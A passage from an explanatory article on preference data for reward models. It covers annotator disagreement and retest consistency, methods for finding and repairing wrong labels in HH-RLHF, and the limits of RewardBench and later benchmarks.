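During training, ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. The researchers estimate it from the share of ties. They count a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted share of each label is close to its share of the annotators' votes.

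The table shows two invented pairs whose responses have equal mean scores. A standard reward model would give both pairs a gap of 0.

| Predicted label | Narrow spread (standard deviation 0.4) | Wide spread (standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 79% | 20% |
| Slight preference, either way | 21% | 35% |
| Significant preference, either way | Under 0.1% | 45% |

For HelpSteer2, the team also trained a model that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if the model predicts that both 1 and 5 are likely.

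Zhang and colleagues measure how well a model detects divisive pairs with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For the standard models, they treat a smaller score gap as a sign of disagreement.

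| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each rating | Not applicable | Not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best new model improves AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. On MultiPref, it predicts individual choices as accurately as before, but on HelpSteer2, the model with the highest AUROC is about two points less accurate.

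An AUROC of 0.648 is still too low for automatic filtering. If 15% of pairs are deeply divisive, as in HelpSteer2, and a developer flags the 10% that the model scores as most divisive, only about 30% of the flagged pairs will be divisive. This assumes that the scores for divisive pairs and for other pairs form bell curves of equal width. Flagging at random would give 15%, so the model could help decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but not which to delete.

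*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts means and spreads, and trains on the vote shares in several datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But a bell curve has only one peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a full distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' ratings often form clusters or fall at opposite extremes, and that its model predicts several peaks more often when people disagree more.

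None of these models identifies the cause of disagreement. If annotators rate greetings at random, a distributional model will learn that greetings are divisive.

### When one person gives several answers

A developer has to ask the same person twice to learn whether an opinion is stable, and few preference datasets include repeated questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this concern from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

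Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person in PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot conversations, and in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

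Many of these cases are weak evidence of unstable opinions. Only 65 of the 136 in PRISM involved identical prompts and responses, and people may reasonably score different responses differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that the researchers expected to affect the ratings. For example, one prompt asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat than the other. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. It was about 55% in a wider pool of nearly 44,000 similar pairs, but that pool probably includes many different responses to the same opening message.

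The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which a person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted these cases by what they thought had caused the difference.

| Judged cause | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
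| Measurement error, such as not reading | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The researchers classified only the inconsistent cases, so the shares in this table don't apply to annotation in general. They also couldn't observe what anyone was thinking. They assumed that people have no opinions about greetings, which largely guaranteed that greetings would end up in the first row. But PRISM's participants rated several answers to an opening message together, so a plain greeting might have looked much better beside a broken reply than beside a warmer one.

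Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. But the second version referred to maximising power output, and someone without technical knowledge might not have recognised the danger. No one rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so part of the 16.7% may be ordinary inconsistency rather than the effect of wording.

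### What the 18.6% figure measures

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. For each annotator, the filter compared how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Annotators whose ratings varied more within themes counted as less consistent. The filter did not use repeated items.

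A difference in values could look like instability on that measure. Someone who thinks every prompt about self-harm is dangerous will give similar ratings throughout the theme, while someone who distinguishes requests for safety advice from requests for methods will give varied ones, however carefully they judge. The more consistent half of annotators did rate prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency, but the filter may instead remove people with more lenient or more discriminating standards.

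The size of the effect is also unclear. The researchers repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less consistent people changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some verdicts would also change with a randomly chosen half, but the researchers don't report how many. Ghafouri and colleagues trained no reward model on the filtered ratings, so their study doesn't show whether the filter would improve one.

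### A three-day retest

A small retest from October 2026 gives more direct evidence. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer drew on their personal information. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
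|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people knew what they had wanted from each question, yet nearly a third of their choices had changed three days later. Some of the changes may have been small, because going from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change. The gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible but uncertain, with a margin of error of about 22 points. The margin for the overall rate is about 11 points, or more if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others.

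The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences, where it was right 72.8% of the time. This makes the test labels more dependable, but the score no longer measures how the model handles pairs where the preference is weak.

A retest also helps interpret disagreement between people. Let R be how often one person repeats a choice, a how often two people agree, and s how often two people have the same stable preference. If there are two options and everyone is equally unstable on every pair, then

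$$a = sR + (1-s)(1-R)$$

Suppose two annotators agree on 65% of pairs. If each repeats 80% of their own choices when retested, s is 0.75, so their stable preferences are opposed on a quarter of pairs. If each repeats only 68%, as in the October retest, s is about 0.92 and their stable preferences are opposed on only 8% of pairs. The same agreement rate can reflect large or small differences between people. Zhang and colleagues had no retests, so they couldn't tell how many of the diverging votes in their data the annotators would have repeated a week later.

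### Whether to remove disagreement or preserve it

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each pair has a better response and that annotators sometimes misidentify it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind. The method estimates how often each annotator chooses A, B or a tie for each possible hidden true preference. It alternates between using these estimates to infer the true preferences and using the inferred preferences to update the estimates. It then drops likely ties and gives contested pairs less weight in training.

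The best argument for this approach is that a 3–2 vote should influence a model less than a 5–0 vote, and that reducing the influence of close votes often works. Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 chatbot directly on MultiPref's pairs. Their method raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, an AI-judged test of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs that annotators were least confident about gave 45.2%. But in a similar comparison, a Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

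Critics can reply that the method measures reliability as agreement with an inferred consensus, so it penalises careful people with unusual tastes, just as removing the annotators who agree least does. A test with one AI judge wouldn't reveal what those people had lost. The HelpSteer2 results also raise doubts about what the method detects. The dataset has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first judgements in the records as one annotator's, all the second judgements as another's, and so on. They found that rating patterns differed by position and took this as useful information about reliability. But the fourth and fifth positions exist only for pairs on which the first three annotators disagreed, so they may differ because those pairs are harder.

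Xu and colleagues argue instead that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself, because it expresses the variety of human values, even if doing so doesn't improve a model's scores. Their best argument is that keeping only majority choices is unfair to minorities, who then have no influence on how the model behaves. Developers can preserve disagreement and still have the system make a decision. Courts issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions, and an AI system could likewise record the case for an answer it didn't choose. Xu and colleagues also distinguish disagreement from ties. Five votes for "equal" show that the labellers are all indifferent, while a split between strong preferences suggests that their values conflict.

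The main difficulty is deciding which disagreements are legitimate. Xu and colleagues don't want to preserve misclicks or misunderstandings, but they acknowledge that these are still hard to separate from real variation. If half the votes on a pair come from people who would answer differently the next day, a model that reproduces the split has learned little about anyone's values.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to check whether people have an opinion at all before deciding how to combine their opinions. The person who gave one greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 is a good example. Averaging those scores wouldn't reveal a preference, and tailoring a model to this person's taste in greetings would be futile.

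Ghafouri and colleagues accept one defence of current practice, that someone who chooses A on 75% of occasions has a measurable weak preference. They reject another, that random ratings cancel out over many annotators, arguing that inconsistent ratings lean towards leniency. However, that argument relies on the filter that may select for strictness rather than stability. They also concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in ordinary preference data.

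Even so, they are right to ask first whether a rater would make the same choice again. The answer is needed both to estimate reliability and to preserve minority views, and a retest can provide it. The evidence doesn't yet justify their further advice to exclude or give less weight to ratings that seem to reflect no opinion, because no one has shown that doing so produces a better reward model.

### A procedure for contested pairs

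A developer can combine repeated items, reworded items and written reasons to sort a sample of contested pairs.

1. Ask the same annotators to judge the pairs again several days later, with their first choices hidden and the order of the responses reversed. If people disagree with themselves about as often as with one another, treat the votes as unstable. Use the average of several judgements, or offer a "no preference" option.
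2. Show annotators who repeated their choice a version of the prompt or question with different wording but the same meaning. If the new wording changes more choices than exact repetition did, rewrite the item before using its labels.
3. Ask for reasons when a choice survives both checks. A reason that is plainly false, such as a complaint about a missing list that is there, points to a mistake. If two people understand "helpful" differently, clarify the guidelines. If they agree on the facts but one values brevity more, keep both votes.

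*VariErr NLI* (2024) made annotators' reasons more informative by having the annotators review them. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 cases and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same people assessed everyone's labels and reasons without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reason has probably found a mistake. If colleagues accept a reason for a label they didn't choose, the label is more likely to be a legitimate alternative.

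Xu and colleagues give an example from a related dataset, in which 100 people judged how two sentences relate. The first says that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second says that advances in electronics come in waves. Of the 100 people, 82 judged that the second follows from the first, 17 that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one that the sentences conflict. The 17 may have thought that electronics could be an exception. The single vote for a conflict looks like a mistake, but that person's written reason would be better evidence of whether it was one than the rarity of the vote.

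Each check has blind spots.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | Careless clicks and changing opinions | Misunderstandings that a person repeats, and why an answer changed |
| Reworded item | Choices that depend on the wording | Unusual interpretations that fit both versions |
| Written reason | False claims and different standards | Influences people don't notice, and reasons invented to justify a random choice |

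Most projects also repeat too few items to judge individual annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. The typical Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, so repeating 5% would give about three repeats. Even with 20 repeats, a consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Repeats are more useful for finding types of item that get unstable answers, such as greetings, because a developer can combine results from many people.

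Some mistakes pass all three checks. An annotator who believes the wrong numbers in a fluent answer about US elections will probably choose it again next week, choose it under different wording, and sincerely give accuracy as the reason. Someone has to look up the numbers to find that mistake.

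## Finding and repairing wrong labels in a finished dataset

A retest needs the original annotators, who are usually no longer available by the time a dataset is public, so an auditor has only the records. In one HH-RLHF record, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The annotator chose a response that suggests trying to drive first, as a test, over one that advises against driving if the user feels drunk and offers to call an Uber.

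Most readers would spot this mistake, but rereading all 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF would cost about as much as labelling them again. Auditors of the dataset have therefore used four main methods to find suspicious labels.

| Method | A label looks suspicious if | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of reward models | Most of the models prefer the rejected response | The models share a taste that people don't |
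| Relabelling | A new judge chooses the other response | The new judge is wrong |
| Influence on training | It makes a reward model worse on trusted examples | The label is right but unlike the trusted examples |
| Conflict with similar records | It clashes with the labels on similar prompts | The prompt is rare or a real exception |

### A committee of reward models

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight leading reward models score both responses in each pair and counted how many models agreed with the annotator.

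| Models that agree with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1–3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4–7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

In one pair where the label contradicted all eight models, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The annotator preferred the response that suggested asking the dog over the one that suggested a bed and toys.

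To find out why labels were unreliable, the researchers had three annotators judge 160 pairs again, 40 from each row of the table. The annotators could also call both responses good or both bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers traced the unreliable labels to six causes.

| Cause | All eight models and most new annotators opposed the label | Most new annotators called both responses bad | New annotators disagreed with one another |
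|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question that depends on taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria, such as brevity or detail | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different strictness | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64% comes from at most 40 pairs, so its margin of error is at least 15 percentage points. It also covers only cases where people had already agreed with the models, so it isn't the error rate for all the labels that conflict with the committee's.

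Yeh and colleagues nevertheless flipped every label that all eight models disagreed with. They kept most pairs on which the models were split, reasoning that these often reflect taste, but deleted the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label. Many of those pairs contained two bad responses.

They then trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4o as judge, the chatbot trained on repaired data won or tied against the one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. A DPO-trained chatbot can also rank responses by how much more likely training has made each one. Ranking accuracy was 72% for the chatbot trained on the original data and 83% for the one trained on repaired data, but each was tested on its own version of the test set, so the repair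 may only have made the test labels easier to predict.

### Relabelling by an AI judge

An earlier audit, *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024), asked GPT-4 four times which response was better in each of the 76,256 pairs in a version of the training set.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chose the annotator's pick at least three times | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 chose the other response at least three times | 20,938 | 27.5% |
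| GPT-4 split two against two | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| The chosen response was toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
| The two responses were identical | 548 | 0.7% |
| One response was empty | 54 | 0.1% |

A program can find the identical and empty responses without judging quality. Pairs of identical responses waste computation but do little harm, because both responses always get the same score. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore stays at log 2 and has no effect on the reward model's parameters.

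GPT-4 may be wrong in some of the 27.5% of cases where it disagrees with the human label, so this figure is not the dataset's error rate. Two human annotators typically disagree with each other about as often. If GPT-4 and the annotators were equally accurate and made independent errors, GPT-4 would be wrong in about half of their disagreements.

Asking GPT-4 four times shows whether it is consistent, but doesn't remove a bias that affects every answer. The prompt template that Liu and colleagues published puts the annotator's choice first. If GPT-4 tended to favour the first response, it would approve too many of the original labels.

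### Influence on training

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for labels that make a reward model worse. They trained a reward model and collected a small set of trusted pairs. For each training record d, they then estimated how the loss on the trusted pairs would change if d counted slightly more in training:

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(d)$$

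The gradient ∇ℓ(d) measures how the loss on record d responds to each of the model's parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse turns the gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move. Multiplying this estimate by the gradient of the trusted loss gives the estimated change in performance on the trusted pairs. If I(d) is positive, the record makes the model worse on those pairs.

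The model had about 42 million trainable parameters, so calculating H exactly was impractical. The researchers approximated it and compressed each record's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

The method was first tested on 15,000 pairs in which 6.56% of the labels had been deliberately flipped to favour the longer response. The influence scores detected the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.80. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the trusted pairs came from HelpSteer2, the AUROC fell to 0.62.

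Min and colleagues then had people check 100 pairs that the method flagged among HH-RLHF's original labels, and 100 random pairs for comparison.

| Pairs | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Comparison with the random pairs shows that the flags are informative. But flipping all 100 flagged labels would correct 47 and spoil 38, so someone still has to read them. In the trusted pairs, the better answer was also short, so this search was designed to find labels that reward length and might well miss the drink-driving record.

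### Conflict with similar records

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, compared each record with its neighbours, the records with the most similar prompts. Their method has five steps:

1. Find the 15 nearest neighbours of each record.
2. Show a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation and both responses, and note the probability it gives to the annotator's choice.
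3. Repeat this 15 times, each time adding one neighbour and its label as an example.
4. Average the changes in log-probability, compare the result with the neighbours' own averages, and flag the extremes in both directions.
5. Have an AI arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each flagged record beside the neighbour that lowered its probability most, and decide whether either label is objectively wrong.

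If the model gives a label a probability of 0.5 on its own and 0.1 given a neighbour, the log probability changes by log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61, which suggests that the two labels follow different rules. The drink-driving record's neighbour was a request for help in cheating out of a drink-driving charge, where the annotator had preferred a refusal. Gemini judged the record's own label wrong.

Large positive changes, by contrast, mostly occur for labels to which the language model already assigned a very low probability, which an example then raised somewhat. These flags therefore depend heavily on the model's own evaluation of the responses.

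| Split | Pairs | Flagged | Flagged labels judged wrong | Random labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 160,800 | 8,500 | 32.4% | 14.9% |
| Test | 8,552 | 450 | 31.5% | 18.4% |

A flagged label was about twice as likely as a random one to be judged wrong, but Gemini still judged most flagged labels correct. The method also misses most errors. If the rates for random labels are right, the training split has about 24,000 wrong labels and the test split about 1,570. The audit confirmed 3,873 (16%) of these in the training split and 191 (12%) in the test split, including faulty neighbours.

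A simpler method was slightly better at identifying wrong labels. Song and colleagues trained a model with DPO for 600 steps and looked for the pairs with the highest loss. This gave an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.657 for neighbour conflict. The two methods used a similar amount of compute, but the simpler one requires training on the unrepaired data first.

Comparing the labels of similar responses can reveal errors that an annotator would repeat when labelling the same response again. In HelpSteer2, one response listed academic sources that the researchers could not verify, yet received 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while a similar response with unverifiable statistics received 1. A check with Gemini confirmed errors in 18 of 70 flagged comparisons from the dataset and in 4 of 70 random ones.

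### Why an AI arbitrator's verdict is not ground truth

For the test split, Song and colleagues also asked Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the flagged pairs. Gemini found an error in 38.4% of them, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. The three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of the 448 pairs that all three could judge. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 33%, so the verdicts share some signal, but not much. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary pairs, since the flagged pairs were selected for being doubtful.

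Agreement between AI systems can also come from shared bias. Suppose a test set of 1,000 pairs includes 100 in which a short, correct answer is paired with a padded one, and the annotators rightly chose the short answer every time. An AI arbitrator biased toward long answers flips 40 of these labels. A reward model with the same bias on those 40 pairs is now scored as correct on them, so its measured accuracy rises by 4 percentage points although the model hasn't changed. Shared biases toward certain formatting or a confident tone can have the same effect.

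Using several models protects against the biases of any one model, but not against biases they all share. The committee of eight reward models may also have shared biases, since developers often train such models on datasets with AI-generated labels, such as UltraFeedback.

Song and colleagues report that three other models rejected the human label on 73–83% of the errors that Gemini confirmed, compared with 35–39% of all test pairs. But two of these models belong to the Qwen family, which was also used to flag the labels, and the third comes from Google, which makes Gemini. The three models also rejected 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. The researchers acknowledge that shared tendencies may explain part of the agreement.

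How a model learns the disputed labels depends less on the arbitrator's opinion. After 1,200 steps of DPO on the full training set, the model's ranking matched the label for 71% of a clean sample of training pairs, but for only 41% of the confirmed errors. The confirmed errors therefore conflict with the general pattern in the rest of the dataset. This could happen because an annotator was careless or because a careful annotator had a minority preference.

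Some verdicts may also reflect different instructions. The arbitrator is told to put harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas Bai and colleagues asked the annotators of the helpfulness pairs to choose the more helpful response.

### What retraining gained

Song and colleagues trained the same model on four versions of the training set. The last column covers the test labels that Gemini had flipped.

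| Training set | Pairs | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on repaired test labels | Accuracy on 142 flipped test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| Nearly all flagged pairs deleted, no arbitrator | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |
| Confirmed errors flipped, or deleted if both labels in a comparison were wrong | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |

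The best version gained 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over the unrepaired data, but each row comes from a single run. Another run on the flipped data, with an earlier version of the training software, gained only 0.1 points on the original test labels. The researchers then continued training from a shared checkpoint five times with repaired data and five times without. The average gain was 0.15 points on the repaired test set. On the 142 flipped labels, it was 3.6 points, or about five pairs, and every run with repaired data did better than every run without it.

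The repair probably had a real but small effect. Changing only the test labels raised the unrepaired model's score by 0.73 points, more than any repair of the training data raised accuracy on the original labels. The arbitrator also added little on this measure, since deleting nearly all the flagged pairs without using it worked almost as well. But that deletion removed nearly 5,000 pairs that Gemini classified as sound.

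### How deletion narrows coverage

A prompt on a rare subject has no close neighbours, so its label may seem to conflict with theirs only because they are about something else. To protect such prompts, Song and colleagues gave each record a uniqueness score:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\text{number of records that have it as a neighbour}}{15}$$

They never deleted a record that scored above 0.9. A score that high means the record was among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other record. This rule protected 2,409 records, only 39 of which were confirmed errors.

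The rule protects isolated prompts but not whole topics. Yeh and colleagues deleted 31% of the harmlessness pairs and no helpfulness pairs, which reduced harmlessness pairs from about 27% of the dataset to 20%. Liu and colleagues removed 903 of the 2,307 pairs in one harmlessness test set as toxic. A reward model could then look accurate on safety because the test set is missing many of the cases in which the chosen response was harmful.

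Djuhera and colleagues observed a similar shift when they filtered and combined five other preference datasets. They kept a pair if its prompt was well written and a reward model agreed with the label and scored the chosen response highly. The share of requests for information fell from 48.6% in TuluDPO, the largest source, to 28.5% in the final dataset, and the share of reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Part of this change came from mixing in the other datasets.

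A Llama model trained on the filtered mixture did slightly better on average than one trained on TuluDPO, but worse at following instructions (79.4% against 80.4%) and at coding (65.6% against 67.2%). After the researchers added back about 20,000 pairs, including some with only average prompts, the scores rose to 81.1% for following instructions and 69.1% for coding.

### A sound repair

The auditor should keep the original labels and put new verdicts in separate columns, along with the reviewer, the reason and the method that flagged the record. Other researchers can then undo a doubtful correction or apply a stricter rule.

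People should review the flagged records mixed with an equal number of random ones, which show how often reviewers would overturn an ordinary label. Reviewers shouldn't see the flags, the original labels or any AI verdict, and the two responses should appear in random order. They also need the options "equally good" and "both bad", and time to look up facts.

Even good reviewers make many correct labels wrong if they relabel everything. Leaving out ties, the survey by Min and colleagues found that about 16% of randomly chosen labels and 55% of flagged labels were wrong. The table uses the earlier estimate that a single annotator is right 84% of the time, and assumes that errors are independent.

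| Who decides | Random records: overturned labels that were right | Flagged records: overturned labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 13% |
| Majority of three | 28% | 6% |

It therefore makes sense to overturn a label only if it was flagged and most of the blind reviewers choose the other response. The auditor can automatically delete pairs with identical or empty responses, but should keep pairs on which reviewers split, since the split may reflect legitimate differences of taste. Comparing the mix of topics and languages before and after the repair will show whether the deletions mainly affected one kind of prompt.

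Reviewers who did not repair the training set should repair the test set, and they should finish before anyone sees the retrained model's score on it. The developer should then train several times on each version of the data, including one with the same number of pairs deleted at random. The developer should report accuracy on both the original and the repaired test labels. If the gain appears only on the repaired labels, the two groups of reviewers may share preferences that the original annotators did not have.

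## Testing what the dataset can show

Developers usually test a preference dataset by training a reward model on it and then testing that model. Each test in the table comes closer than the one before to showing whether the dataset is useful in practice. The later tests cost more, and their results depend on more than the dataset.

| Test | Procedure | Data needed | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
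| Held-out labels | Set some prompts aside, train on the rest, and count how often the reward model scores the annotator's choice higher | Labelled pairs whose prompts appear nowhere in training | The labels are correct |
| Outside benchmark | Do the same with another team's test pairs | Pairs with checked labels, from other prompts and models | The dataset with the higher score has better labels |
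| Best-of-N | Sample several answers to each task, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and grade it | Tasks with checkable answers, or people to judge the selected answers | The reward model will also train a good policy |
| Training a policy | Run reinforcement learning with the reward model and compare the policy before and after | Training prompts, and a measure of quality that doesn't use the reward model | A rising reward score means that the answers are improving |

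### Accuracy on held-out labels

High accuracy on held-out pairs shows that the reward model has learned a pattern in the labels that also applies to new prompts. The pattern may still be a bad one, because the test labels have the same faults as the training labels. If annotators always chose the longer response, a reward model could learn that rule and score nearly 100%. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because disagreements between annotators limit the score a model can reach, and some test sets, such as HH-RLHF's, contain wrong labels.

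Accuracy can also stay high when many labels are randomly wrong. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four language models on each. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the reward model kept more than 90% of its best accuracy. The lowest figure was 79%, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. This 79% is worse than it sounds, because a model that was right 70% of the time would still keep 71% of that accuracy if it guessed at random.

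The Bradley-Terry formula explains why most of the models did well. If everyone prefers A to B in many similar pairs and 30% of the labels are then flipped, 70% still favour A. The reward model gives A a much lower probability of being preferred but still ranks it first, and accuracy measures only the ranking. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels. Real errors can do more harm than random flips, because a habit that labellers share, such as favouring long answers, pushes many labels in the same direction.

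Held-out accuracy can also improve without a matching gain on an outside benchmark. In the same study, more training data raised held-out accuracy on all four datasets, but often left RewardBench scores unchanged or lowered them.

### RewardBench's artefacts and saturation

Ai2's *RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, sorts its tasks into four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

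Some of the tasks require little judgement. In the mathematics tasks, the answer was in a box in the chosen solution and under the heading "# Answer" in the rejected one. A reward model that favoured boxed answers could therefore pick the right solution without checking any mathematics. For some Chat-Hard prompts, GPT-4 had decided which response was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. Wang and colleagues dropped the benchmark in 2025, citing these artefacts and saturation, as the best models already scored above 95%.

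*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. Scores were positively related overall, but models that scored above 90 on RewardBench were not consistently better on the other benchmarks than models that scored around 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not independent signs of progress.

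### HelpSteer2 against HH-RLHF

These problems affect Wang and colleagues' comparison of HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF, which used the same Llama 3 70B base model. The table breaks down the overall scores by category.

| Category | HelpSteer2 (about 10,000 pairs) | HH-RLHF (about 160,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.3 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 80.3 | 54.6 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 81.2 |
| Reasoning | 90.7 | 65.6 |
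| Overall | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| Prior Sets (optional, not in the overall score) | 66.5 | 68.8 |

The overall gap is far too large to be due to chance. It comes from three of the four categories. In the fourth, ordinary chat, HH-RLHF was ahead. HH-RLHF also did slightly better on Prior Sets, which come from older preference datasets.

It is tempting to credit HelpSteer2's more careful labelling, but the datasets and the training differed in other ways:

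- **Kind of label.** HelpSteer2 has ratings, while HH-RLHF has only choices.
- **Prompts.** HH-RLHF's are simpler and less varied.
- **Responses.** HH-RLHF's came from weaker models.
- **Training.** The model saw HelpSteer2 twice and HH-RLHF once. The researchers searched for a good learning rate for HelpSteer2 and reused the same settings for HH-RLHF, which might have needed others.

Weaker responses could explain much of the gap in Chat-Hard. A reward model trained on pairs of poor answers will have difficulty learning to choose between a good answer and an excellent one, even if every label is right.

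To isolate the effect of label quality, a developer would have to relabel HH-RLHF's pairs by HelpSteer2's method and train a separate reward model on each version. The nearest evidence is the repair of HH-RLHF described in the previous section, which gained about half a percentage point. But that repair changed only a small share of the labels, and the researchers measured the gain on HH-RLHF's test split instead of RewardBench.

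### The current benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving the reward model one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The benchmark covers factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the right answers.

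Most of these labels record correctness instead of personal preference. For example, a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and two language models must agree on whether an answer is factually accurate. A dataset that teaches a reward model people's taste in stories could therefore be useful even if the model scores badly on this benchmark.

The table gives scores for two strong systems. The first is an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on 40 million public preference pairs, some with their labels reversed. The second, from *Skill-RM* (2026), is a 27-billion-parameter language model that judges answers using written evaluation instructions.

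| Benchmark | Content | Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Skill-RM (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four answers | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, with right and wrong answers in three styles | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs that test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 83.4 | 82.1 |
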